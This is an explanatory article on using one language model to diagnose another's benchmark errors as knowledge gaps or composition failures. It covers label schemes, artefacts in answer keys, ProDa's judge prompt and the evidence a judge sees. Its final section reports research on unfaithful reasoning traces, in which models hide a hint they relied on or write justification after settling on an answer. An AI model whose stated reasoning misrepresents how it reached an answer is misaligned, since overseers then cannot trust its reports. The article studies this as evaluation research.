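# Using a language model to sort another model's errors into knowledge gaps and composition failures, and how far to trust the result

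## What the diagnosis claims, and why a wrong answer does not settle it

Error diagnosis by language model uses one language model to explain another's mistakes. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Developers measure such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer that counts as correct. A benchmark score is the share of questions on which the model's answer matched the reference. The score doesn't explain why the model missed the other questions, which developers need to know to fix it.

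Reading errors by hand is slow because even a strong model can make thousands of them on a benchmark with many thousands of questions. A common shortcut is to have a second language model, the judge, explain the errors of the first, the diagnosed model. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the wrong answer and sometimes the reasoning trace (the text the diagnosed model wrote before answering), and it names a cause for the error.

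In the simplest scheme, the judge chooses between two labels. A knowledge gap is an error the diagnosed model makes because it lacks a fact or concept, or confuses it with another. A composition failure is an error the model makes because it wrongly combines pieces of knowledge, even though it has all the pieces it needs. *Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split in ProDa, a system whose debugger labels each benchmark error and then generates new training data to match the label.

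### One wrong answer, three causes

The reference answer to "Was the Eiffel Tower finished before Charlie Chaplin was born?" is "yes", because builders finished the tower on 31 March 1889 and Chaplin's birth is usually dated 16 April 1889. Nobody has found a birth certificate for Chaplin, and according to Family Tree's *Charlie Chaplin's missing birthday*, a newspaper notice of May 1889 gives 15 April, but the answer is "yes" on either date.

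Suppose the diagnosed model answers "no". It may have no date for the tower. Without one, it can't make the comparison and has to guess, and a blind guess between "yes" and "no" is wrong about half the time.

The model may also have the date of the wrong event. DW's *Happy Birthday, Eiffel Tower!* gives March 1889 for the tower's completion and 15 May for its opening to the public. A model that uses the opening date as the completion date, and then compares the dates correctly, answers "no" without any error in logic. A model could easily pick up this confusion from published texts. EBSCO's reference article *Eiffel Tower Opens*, for example, puts the public opening on 31 March.

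Or the model may have both dates right but put them in the wrong order, for instance by comparing 31 with 16 and ignoring the months.

The missing date and the mixed-up date are both knowledge gaps, while the faulty comparison is a composition failure. The benchmark records the same answer, "no", for all three. A correct answer doesn't settle the diagnosis either, because a model without any date will guess "yes" half the time. A model that uses the opening date and also compares the dates backwards will answer correctly because the two errors cancel.

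### What the label predicts

The judge does not look inside the diagnosed model, where the cause of the error lies, so its label is a hypothesis. If the model lacked the tower's completion date, or had the opening date in its place, then telling it that builders finished the tower on 31 March 1889 should turn the "no" into a "yes". If the model already had both dates and compared them wrongly, the same information should change little. The contrast is not perfectly clean, since dates written out in the question may be easier to compare than dates the model has to recall first. Still, it gives the label a meaning apart from the judge's opinion, and researchers can test the label by asking the model for each fact separately or by supplying the facts.

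*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a math problem with two intermediate steps, each of which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved in all eight attempts. The researchers then gave it the full problem along with a list of the steps and the answers to both, and it failed all eight attempts. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the problem in six of eight attempts with the same help, which shows that the help can be enough. A missing intermediate result therefore cannot explain Qwen3-8B's failure. However, the researchers left out the last step to avoid giving away the answer, so the model may still have lacked something that step required.

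A judge that sees only the question and the wrong answer has not run that experiment, so its label is a guess about what the result would be.

### The compositionality gap

Separating failures of combination from failures of knowledge became a standard measurement in 2022, when Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they tested the GPT-3 family of models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that took two steps of recall. For example, giving the birth year of a book's author requires recalling who the author is and then when that person was born. The researchers keep only the questions for which the model answers both steps correctly when asked separately. The gap is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong when the steps are combined. In 2022 that share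 was about 40%, according to Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*.

Li and colleagues also studied the form such failures take in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. Most often, the model stopped halfway. When asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France". In other cases it skipped the middle step. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy", which fits Chinaglia but not football. Unlike the "no" about the Eiffel Tower, an answer like "France" gives some evidence of what caused the error.

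The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it at 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tried and 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering. Their tasks and prompts differ from those of 2022, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 40%. Newer models can also answer some multi-step questions without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, Gemini 3 Pro had to answer immediately and got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right. The questions used the sort of facts that models can already recall.

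### Having a fact is a matter of degree

The compositionality gap is based on the assumption that a model has a fact if it answers the sub-question about it correctly. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) object in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer does not show that the model can produce the fact again inside a longer question. They therefore also required the model to answer every rewording of the question about each fact correctly. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that a single correct answer would have let through, and in those cases it was at best partly true that the model had the facts.

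The most thorough evidence on stored but unrecalled facts comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts per question. They counted a fact as stored if the model, shown the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, could supply it in more than half of the gradable attempts. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same mark on four separate questions without the passage, two of them reversed. For example, the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and a model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk.

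By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered directly, they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts, and when they could reason first, they still missed 11–12%. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure pages, but when it answered directly, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. The facts come from an encyclopedia that developers very likely train on, so storage may be lower for specialist material.

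A cue much shorter than a whole passage can also bring out a fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) to continue from. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. When the correct first token had ranked between second and fifth among the model's candidates, the cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors. When more than a thousand other tokens had ranked higher, it corrected fewer than one in three. Sok and colleagues warn that a successful cue does not by itself prove that the fact was stored, because the cue gives away part of the answer. For example, if the question is when builders finished the Eiffel Tower, the cue "31" rules out the five months that have fewer than 31 days. On a yes-or-no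 question the cue would be the entire answer, so the method works only on the separate questions about the dates.

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put reworded questions to 13 models after checking that the meaning had not changed. Overall accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. These results are compatible because the tests compared overall performance under two styles of wording, and individual questions can switch in both directions without changing the total. If a model fails a question only when it is paraphrased, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a practical sign that the model may have the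 fact but not hold it steadily, since it is hard to determine directly whether the model "knows" it.

Faghih and colleagues therefore count both the questions that a model gets right under at least one wording and those it gets right under all of them. Guessing can inflate the first, more lenient count on yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed independently on five wordings of the Eiffel Tower question would have a 31 in 32 chance of being right at least once and a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time.

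Some errors therefore fall between the two labels, though the judge must still pick one. Suppose a model gives 31 March as the completion date in five attempts out of eight, and answers "no" to the full question because it didn't recall the date that time. This is not a clear knowledge gap, because the model can often produce the date, nor a clear composition failure, because the model was missing a fact when it answered.

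### A single failure and a lasting deficit

Models also combine facts inconsistently. A composition failure is one wrong answer to one question, whereas a compositional reasoning deficit is a tendency to such failures across questions of some kind. Qwen3-8B's eight failures on the mathematics problem rule out bad luck on a single attempt, but they cannot establish a deficit because they concern only one problem.

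Yu and colleagues come closer, because they tested many questions of the same form. One task was to put two events in order, as the Eiffel Tower question requires. They compared three models that were about equally consistent on the underlying facts, and counted a question only if the model had passed the checks on every fact in it. Qwen3-8B made no errors in 17 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made 3 in 25, and DeepHermes-3, which had learned by imitating written reasoning, made 9 in 19. The samples are small, but a model that misorders about half of the pairs of events whose dates it reliably gives can fairly be said to have a deficit.

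Such a deficit can be narrow. Qwen3-8B made no errors on pairs of events but failed on 13 of 14 questions that required ranking four. The deficit can also depend on how the model has to answer. When Yu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning first, 70–75% of the failures disappeared, so many of them came from having to answer without written reasoning, not from a permanent inability. One "no" about the tower supports, at most, the claim that a composition failure occurred once, under the conditions of that test.

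### Why developers want to know

The two causes call for different training. A model that has the opening date in place of the completion date needs the right fact, ideally set beside the wrong one, because practice in comparing dates would only make it reach "no" more reliably. A model that has both dates but misorders them does need that practice, and more articles about the tower wouldn't help it. ProDa's debugger accordingly generates examples that contrast the confused concepts when it diagnoses a knowledge gap, and worked solutions that spell out the steps when it diagnoses a deficit in combining knowledge.

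Experiments on small models support the idea that learning facts does not by itself teach a model to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-step combinations. The network could then form new combinations if the second fact was one of those used in combinations during training. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training ran, even though the network answered the single facts correctly. It was not missing any facts, so training it on more could not have helped. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) contains a similar result for a held-out group of people. The model correctly named a person's friend and gave the friend's birthday, but failed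 when asked for the birthday of that person's friend. Both settings are artificial, and a large model trained on ordinary text has been trained on far more combinations.

A model may fail to recall a fact that it has stored, which complicates the choice of training. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or broader training data for facts that the model has not stored. For stored facts that it fails to recall, they suggest later stages of training, which can improve how a model uses its knowledge, and letting the model reason before it answers. In their tests of reasoning models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts that they had not stored. If a judge labels both kinds of error "knowledge gap", both will be given the same remedy.

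## Defining the labels and removing errors that fit neither

Before a judge can sort errors, each label needs a written definition. The label scheme also specifies how many labels there are, whether an error can have more than one, the order in which the judge checks for them, and what the judge does when the evidence is inconclusive. Each of these choices changes the final counts, even if the errors stay the same.

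### Two labels or more

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that look simple but depend on a complete list. One question uses the eight parts of the digestive tract listed in US National Cancer Institute training material: mouth, pharynx, oesophagus, stomach, small intestine, large intestine, rectum and anus. The model must work out whether more parts come before or after the stomach. Three come before and four after, so the correct option is that one more part comes after the stomach than before it.

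The researchers then read 100 randomly chosen errors by Gemini-3-Flash, which had answered 65% of the questions correctly, and gave each error exactly one label. They found 42 completeness errors, in which the model left out or misstated needed items. In 38 application errors, the model identified the relevant knowledge but filtered, counted or compared it wrongly. In 17 awareness errors, it did not recognise what knowledge the question required and relied on the answer options or surface cues. The remaining 3 were artefacts, meaning apparent errors that come from grading, answer format or a defective question.

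Completeness errors are roughly knowledge gaps, and application errors are roughly composition failures. Awareness errors are harder to place. A model that does not recognise that it needs to list the parts of the digestive tract may know all eight, so more facts might not help it, but it hasn't combined anything wrongly either. A judge with only two labels must still choose one for these 17 errors. Counting them as composition failures brings that category to 55 of the 97 errors that are not artefacts (57%), while counting them as knowledge gaps brings that category to 59 (61%). The instruction on how to label awareness errors therefore determines which category looks like the model's main problem.

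Arithmetic slips are also hard to classify. A model that has the right formula and numbers but multiplies incorrectly has all the knowledge it needs, which suggests a composition failure. Yet a calculator would fix the error, while practice in combining facts might not. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to a lack of specific knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstood questions and 10% to other causes.

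Adding labels solves some of these problems, but judges are often unreliable at fine distinctions. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the steps in models' answers to questions on US civil procedure. The labels for a faulty premise were misinterpretation, irrelevant premise and factual hallucination. GPT-4o often chose a different label from the human evaluators, for instance calling a misinterpretation irrelevant or hallucinated. A redesigned judge that explained each error as well as naming it detected 84–91% of the faulty premises, so detecting a faulty premise was evidently easier than classifying it.

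Two labels for causes are therefore enough for a developer choosing between two kinds of repair, as long as the scheme has a written rule for awareness errors and arithmetic slips. The scheme also needs a label for artefacts and one for errors whose cause the judge can't determine.

### One label per error or several

An error can have more than one cause, and some schemes allow for this. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiHard, a benchmark built by making ordinary multiple-choice questions harder. The four original options become statements I to IV, and the new options combine them, as in "only I" or "neither III nor IV". The model must select every new option that is true.

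The researchers labelled 408 failures. In 86 of them the model misjudged the statements, in 367 it turned its judgements into the wrong set of options, and in 9 it made an error producing the response. These counts add up to 462 because a failure can have more than one label. For example, a model that misjudges a statement may then select the wrong options.

Liu and colleagues conclude that combination is the dominant problem, at 90% of failures, but some of those failures began with a misjudged statement. If every failure received at least one label, the published counts give a range for how many involved combination alone. The other two labels cover 86 misjudgements and 9 response failures, so at most 95 failures carry either one, which leaves at least 313 with only the combination label. If all 9 response failures are also among the 86 misjudgements, the number rises to 322. Combination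 was therefore the only recorded fault in 77–79% of failures. It is still the dominant problem, but a developer estimating how many failures better combination alone might fix should use that range rather than 90%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoid the double counting by telling the judge to name only the first major error, since an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong. This keeps the totals simple, but it can hide a second problem that would have made the model fail even without the first.

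An experiment in KnowledgeBerg suggests that errors often have a second cause. Zhang and colleagues gave eleven open models the complete list that each question required, told them to reason step by step, or did both. Average accuracy was 31.9% without help, 33.9% with the list, 34.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 46.8% with both. Each added about two percentage points on its own, but together they added about 15. If a judge had given each error a single label and the developer had fixed only that cause, many of the errors would have remained. It is safer to record one main cause for the totals and any second cause in a separate field.

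### Letting the categories emerge from the errors

A developer can also ask a judge to describe each error freely, without fixing the labels first, and then group the descriptions. ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, works this way. The judge receives the question, the wrong answer and, where they exist, the reference answer and other models' correct answers. It lists the facts and steps that a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each of them, and gives the first major error a short title. A language model then groups the titles into categories, revising the list of categories as it processes more batches.

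The researchers applied the method to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets and arrived at 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by missing required elements, as when a model answers only part of a question or ignores a constraint. The researchers consider this second problem neglected. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing elements. A judge with only two labels would have had to give each of these errors one of them, even if neither fit.

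*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, in which the judge writes a critique and a score for each response. The tool groups the critiques of imperfect responses into recurring issues and links each response to one or more of them. Developers can let the judge look for any issue, give it task-specific criteria, or supply a fixed list of issues. On the technical question set TechQA, task-specific criteria made the judge more sensitive to answers that misrepresented the source documents, while without criteria it found answers that ended abruptly. The judge's instructions therefore affect the result even when the categories aren't fixed in advance.

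Categories that emerge in this way often describe what is wrong with an answer without explaining it. For example, CLEAR found "Omission of relevant links or references" in answers from the model Mixtral. The model may not have had the references, or it may have had them and left them out. ErrorAtlas has separate categories for factual errors and misidentified concepts, but mistaking the Eiffel Tower's opening for its completion could fit either. Its category for incomplete reasoning could cover both a missing fact and a failure to use a known fact.

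Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the category assignments by having another language model choose between the assigned category and one picked at random, and it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. The test is lenient because a random alternative is usually far from the correct category, while the difficult choices are between similar categories.

These methods are most useful for finding out which kinds of error a fixed scheme must cover. A developer can use them to derive categories from a sample of errors, assign each category to a cause, and then give the judge a fixed list for labeling the remaining errors.

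ErrorMap's judge may also report that it found no error, or label an error "hard to analyze" if it is ambiguous or lacks context. Only 48 of 7,049 errors got that label. The researchers had chosen datasets on which models explain their answers, which makes errors easier to interpret. But the count would also be low if the judge tended to choose another label when the cause was unclear, so it is weak evidence that the other labels are right.

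### When the model leaves a premise unstated

The hardest errors to label are those in which every reason the model gives is true but the conclusion is wrong. In one question from the study by Mishra and colleagues, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans after that. The model must name the state where she is legally domiciled. Many models answer Montana because the course lasts only two years. The correct answer is Colorado, because domicile requires an intention to stay indefinitely, and having no definite plan to leave is enough for that.

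Suppose a model writes that domicile requires an intention to stay indefinitely, that Marla's course lasts two years, and that she is therefore domiciled in Montana. Both premises are true, but the model never states what "indefinitely" means in law. It could have written the same answer because it never learned the legal meaning, or because it learned the meaning but failed to apply it here.

Mishra and colleagues argue that when a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct premises, the premises are incomplete. Either they leave out something the conclusion needs, or the model failed to write down a key premise. Choosing between the two labels depends on judging whether a set of premises is sufficient, which they report automatic evaluators struggle to do.

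Taken literally, their argument would leave no errors to label as composition failures, because any bad inference can be described as a missing premise. If a model writes both dates correctly and then puts 31 March after 16 April, one could say that it lacked the premise "March comes before April". A label scheme therefore needs a limit on which missing pieces count as knowledge gaps. A reasonable limit is to count facts and definitions that someone might have to look up, and to treat ordinary operations, such as ordering two dates, as part of combining them.

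Studies differ in how they separate knowledge errors from reasoning errors. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on using language models to match patients with clinical trials, found that several papers treat "lack of knowledge" and "incorrect reasoning" as independent errors, although missing knowledge often leads to incorrect reasoning. The survey itself classifies lack of knowledge as a kind of reasoning error, alongside failing to recall a fact and failing to infer something from the context. The same error may therefore count as a reasoning error in one study and a knowledge error in another, so readers can't compare the studies' percentages without comparing their definitions.

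The prompt helps classify the error in Marla's case. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the relevant legal rules with each question, including an explanation of indefinite intent, so the model did not have to know the rule beforehand, though it may still have misread the text. Their label "misinterpretation" covers misunderstanding a rule, ignoring it and applying it wrongly, so it includes both knowledge gaps and composition failures. When the prompt doesn't contain the missing premise, the judge has no evidence of whether the model knew it.

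### A sample decision rule

The following rule puts these choices in a fixed order. The judge stops at the first label that applies.

1. Check that the question has one correct answer, that the reference answer is correct, and that the grader read the model's answer properly. If any of these checks fails, label the error an artefact.
2. Before reading the model's reasoning, list the facts and definitions that the reference answer depends on. Count any that the prompt supplies as pieces the model has.
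3. If the model misstates a piece that the prompt didn't supply, or says that it doesn't know it, and this affects the answer, label the error a knowledge gap.
4. If the model states every remaining piece correctly, label the error a composition failure.
5. Otherwise, label the error "cannot tell" and ask the diagnosed model for the missing piece in a separate question.

The judge checks for a knowledge gap before a composition failure because a conclusion drawn from a wrong fact is weak evidence of how well the model combines facts. This order could inflate the number of knowledge gaps if the judge included every small inaccuracy, so a factual mistake counts as a knowledge gap only if it affects the answer. If a model dates Chaplin's birth to 15 April instead of 16 April and then places it before 31 March, the error is a composition failure, because correcting the date would not fix the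 answer. If a misstated fact affects the answer and the model also makes a bad inference, the judge records the inference as a second fault.

In an invented error on the question about the digestive tract, the model lists seven parts, leaving out the pharynx. It counts two parts before the stomach and four after it, and answers that the later group is larger by two. It counted correctly but from an incomplete list, so the rule labels the error a "knowledge gap". If it had listed all eight parts but counted only three after the stomach, the label would have been "composition failure". Even in this example the label is provisional, because a model can leave an item out of one list and include it in the next.

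Under this rule, the answer that Marla is domiciled in Montana is a composition failure because the prompt explained what "indefinitely" means. Without the legal text, the label would be "cannot tell". A bare "no" to the question about the Eiffel Tower also gets that label because it contains neither date.

The third error comes from LogiHard, where Claude Opus 4.6 had to assess a scholar's argument. The scholar noted that ethnic groups who neither smoke nor drink live shorter lives than groups who do, and inferred that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. Statement II was that the abstaining groups have a monotonous diet very high in calories. Statement III was that smoking and drinking are major causes of lung and liver cancer, the two leading causes of death. The model decided that both statements challenge the argument, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV", which is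 correct according to the answer key.

Liu and colleagues present this as a typical failure of combination, but if statement III does challenge the argument, the model was right to reject the option. The model's answer differs from the answer key on statement III itself, and is at least defensible. The original question seems to have asked which statement challenges the argument most effectively, and the conversion then marked every statement except the best one as false. Either the answer key is wrong and the error is an artefact, or the model misjudged statement III but still combined its judgements correctly.

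### Artefacts that pass for composition failures

The LogiHard example illustrates a general problem, because artefacts naturally resemble composition failures. Suppose the reference answer to a question is wrong. A model that has every needed fact and combines them correctly will give a different answer, and the grader will mark it wrong. If a developer then asks about each fact separately, the model will get them all right, and the error will count towards the compositionality gap.

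Wang and colleagues' OracleLadder tests whether models that solve each step of a math problem can also solve the whole. Depending on the model, 33–48% of problems appeared to show composition failures. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and flagged 22–29% of them for each model as grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the grading software could not read or a defective reference answer. Removing them reduced the share to 24–37% of problems. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so in this test these errors distorted the estimated rate of composition failures more than the comparison between models.

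A review by a language model can also remove genuine failures. When GPT-5.5 regraded 997 responses, it accepted 12.7% that the software had rejected and rejected 0.1% that the software had accepted. In a blind check of 34 disagreements, about two-thirds were due to overly strict software or defective reference answers. In the rest, GPT-5.5 was too lenient, mostly because it gave credit for unfinished work.

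People miss artefacts as well. Wang and colleagues retested 18 problems they had judged to be genuine composition failures, and found defective reference answers in 5 and a wrong answer to an intermediate step in another. They also found that some of their lists of steps left out a step the solution needed, which can make a knowledge gap look like a composition failure.

Other faults can also inflate the rate of composition failure. Yu and colleagues treat their rate as an upper bound because format problems and distracting material in the question can raise it. Having the model always choose the most probable next token can raise it too, because the output sometimes degenerates.

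Some faults in the final answer are real errors rather than artefacts. In another LogiHard question, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly worked out that "today" was a Thursday and noted that three options were true, but selected only one despite instructions to select all correct options. According to Liu and colleagues, 58% of responses to the converted questions stopped after one or two correct options even though the model had recognised others in its reasoning. A scheme should record such errors separately from failures of logic, because the model had already done the logic and may only need to learn to report all its results.

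The share of artefacts also depends on how broadly a scheme defines them. The KnowledgeBerg figure of 3 in 100 covers only parsing and format problems, so it doesn't measure how many reference answers were wrong.

The share of artefacts measured on one model also doesn't carry over to a better one. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and each produces an apparent error. If a model makes 380 genuine errors, artefacts are 5% of its apparent errors. If it makes only 20, artefacts are half, and a developer who doesn't check for them would spend half the repair effort on questions the model had answered correctly.

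## Deciding what the judge sees

A judge can tell a knowledge gap from a composition failure only if it has some evidence of which facts the diagnosed model had. Developers choose how much of that evidence to provide. ProDa is a useful example because its developers published the judge's prompt, which contains very little such evidence.

### From a textbook to a label

ProDa starts with textbook-level documents in 16 disciplines, cut into passages. From each passage, a language model extracts one reasoning chain, a series of steps (about nine on average) where each leads to the next. The model then splits the chains into relations, which link one step to the next, and lists the concepts that appear in the relations, each with a short definition. In a chain about electrolysis, one relation is that the movement of ions towards the electrodes leads to competition over which ions discharge. One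 concept is the electrochemical series, the ranking that determines the order of discharge. Pan and colleagues extracted 43,953 chains, 186,784 relations and 227,869 concepts.

ProDa uses the chains to write benchmark questions, and the concepts and relations to write training data. Most questions have several correct options, and the model must select all of them and no others. ProDa produces a wrong option by replacing a concept in the chain with a related one, reversing a relation, or stopping the chain early so that the conclusion is incomplete. It records the chain, relations and concepts behind each question.

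After training a model on the data and testing it on the questions, ProDa sends each error to the judge. The prompt contains the question, the correct answer, the model's answer, the question type, the subject and the chain ID. The judge must return a label, the core concept involved, one or two sentences on why the answer is wrong, a suggested repair and a confidence score. The label is either "concept_gap", ProDa's name for a knowledge gap, or "capability_deficit", its name for a composition failure. The word "deficit" suggests a lasting weakness, though the judge sees only one error at a time. The prompt has no label for artefacts or for errors whose cause the judge can't determine. Its output template also has a confidence score of 0.9 filled in, which the judge may copy.

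The chain ID is a code such as "chain-110007". Software could use it to look up the chain, but the judge sees only the code, so it must work out from its own knowledge which facts the question needs. The researchers describe the judge as also receiving the relations and concepts, but the published prompt doesn't include them. ProDa passes definitions and facts to the language model that writes the repair data, but only after the judge has chosen the label.

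The judge also has no reasoning to read, because the diagnosed model had to answer with option letters alone and the software stopped it after 15 tokens. This format may also cause composition failures, since most of the ones Yu and colleagues observed disappeared once the models could reason in writing.

### What the definitions cover and what the prompt asks

Pan and colleagues also define the two labels formally, in terms of the training data. An error is a concept gap if the training data insufficiently represent at least one concept or relation in the question's chain, and a reasoning deficit if they adequately represent every concept and relation but not the way the chain combines them. The prompt doesn't mention training data. It describes a concept gap as unclear understanding, confusion or missing knowledge, and a capability deficit as weak reasoning, failure in multi-step reasoning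 or broken logical chains.

The definitions and the prompt can lead to different labels. Suppose the training data include several items on the Eiffel Tower's completion date, but the model still gives the opening date. This confusion is a concept gap according to the prompt, but it doesn't meet the formal condition for one, because the data cover the date. Or suppose the training data lack the completion date, but the model learned it earlier, in pretraining. If the model then compares the two dates wrongly, the error is a concept gap under the formal condition but a capability deficit under the prompt.

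Software could check what the training data cover without a judge. Every training item carries the IDs of the relations and concepts it covers, which can be compared with the IDs attached to each question. In the first round, only this comparison can separate the two formal definitions, because ProDa builds the first training set from concepts and relations alone. None of the items covers a whole chain, so every error involves a combination that the data lack.

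The comparison would find gaps. In physics, ProDa extracted 16,535 relations and generated 10,000 training items. Under the instructions for writing them, 9,307 items cover one relation each and the other 693 cover up to four, so the items can cover at most 12,079 relations. That leaves out more than a quarter of the relations extracted. The researchers do not say how many items make coverage adequate, and they do not report making this comparison. The comparison would help a developer decide which data to add, but it would not show what the model had learned from the existing data.

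### The published counts

The researchers published an example diagnostic report for a version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on ProDa's data. The model answered 9,268 of 14,072 questions correctly, or 65.86%. Of its 4,804 errors, the judge labelled 1,509 as concept gaps and 3,093 as capability deficits. The remaining 202 are in neither count, with no explanation in the report. Even if all 202 were concept gaps, capability deficits would still make up 64% of the errors.

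The report includes two sample errors that received different labels:

| | Optics question | Mechanics question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Bright and dark fringes from a single slit | Equilibrium equations for a curved slender rod |
| Correct options | A, B, D | A, B, C |
| Model's answer | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Judge's explanation | The model misunderstood the conditions for the fringes | The model failed to assess the prerequisites for the equations |
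| Suggested repair | Review diffraction and interference | Train on multi-step problems |
| Label | concept_gap | capability_deficit |

In both cases, the model selected all four options when only three were correct. The judge gave almost the same explanation for each, that the model misjudged the conditions under which something holds. The judge may have responded to the wording of the questions, since one concerns a physical phenomenon and the other a derivation. The model may also often select every option on questions of this type, which would fit neither label. A developer could check by counting how often it does this.

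In another published case, on trade law, the model mistook a United States proposal for the ruling of a World Trade Organization panel, and the judge model classified this as a capability deficit. But someone could look up whether the panel adopted the proposal, so the error could equally be a knowledge gap.

Readers could assess these labels more easily if they knew which model produced them. Pan and colleagues don't name the judge in the paper or on the project page, and according to the README for ProDa's code, users configure a language model of their choice. None of these documents describes people checking the labels. Retraining on the repair data raised the model's score to 70.79%, but this tests the whole procedure, not just the labels. Language models also wrote the questions and the answer key, so when the model's answer differs from the key, the mistake may be in the question or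 the key.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 as the judge in its error analysis. o3 received the correct answer and the models' full responses, including their reasoning, and its labels closely matched those of human experts. However, the labels were hallucination, omission and incompleteness, which don't identify the causes of errors.

### Four levels of evidence

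Developers can give a judge much more information than ProDa does. The table uses the question "Was the Eiffel Tower finished before Chaplin was born?", with an invented trace and test results.

| Evidence | Example | What the judge can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "No" | The conclusion is wrong | Which facts the model had |
| Reasoning trace | "Builders finished the tower on 15 May, after Chaplin's birth" | The model wrote a wrong date and compared it correctly | Whether the written date led to the answer |
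| Source facts | Completion on 31 March, opening on 15 May | The wrong date is the opening date | Whether the model can also produce the right date |
| Component tests | Asked only for the completion date, the model gives 31 March in seven of eight attempts | The model usually has the right date | Whether it recalled that date during the original question |

An answer on its own is the weakest evidence, but well-designed options can make it more informative. ProDa could give the judge a record of how it made each wrong option. If a model accepts an option that swaps two related concepts, the model may have confused them. If it accepts a conclusion that stops a step early, it may not have followed the chain to the end. This evidence would still be weak, because a model that never learned the last relation could make the same choice.

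Giving the judge the source facts from the textbook helps little if it otherwise sees only the model's answer. The facts show why the answer is wrong, but not why the model chose it. They are more useful when the judge also has the model's reasoning trace, because it can then compare what the model wrote with the facts.

Component tests can overturn a diagnosis based on the other evidence. In the example, the trace and the source both suggest a knowledge gap. But the model usually gives the right date when asked for it directly, so it may only have failed to recall the date within the longer question.

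### When the trace does not show the cause

A reasoning trace helps with diagnosis only if the mistake in it is the one that led to the wrong answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. If the hint led to a wrong answer, a judge reading the trace would look for the cause in the stated reasoning, where it doesn't appear.

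Most benchmark questions contain no planted hints, so these experiments don't show how often the trace of an ordinary error is misleading. But *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too, and other work in which faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one benchmark applies to another.

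A trace may be unfaithful because the model settled on an answer before writing the reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes growing evidence that standard models often do this and then use the text to justify the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises related work, including a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed, and evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do well. These findings suggest that a judge should be more careful about blaming a step in the trace if the model gives the same wrong answer with and without written reasoning.

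*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for faithfulness. The trace must determine the answer, it must include all the information from the prompt that affects the answer, and the model must use the trace, so that changing it changes the answer. The third condition suggests a way to check a single diagnosis. Suppose the trace wrongly dates the tower's completion to 15 May. The developer changes the date to 31 March and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes "yes", the written date probably mattered. If it stays "no", the wrong date may not have caused the error, and the judge should not label it a knowledge gap based on the trace.

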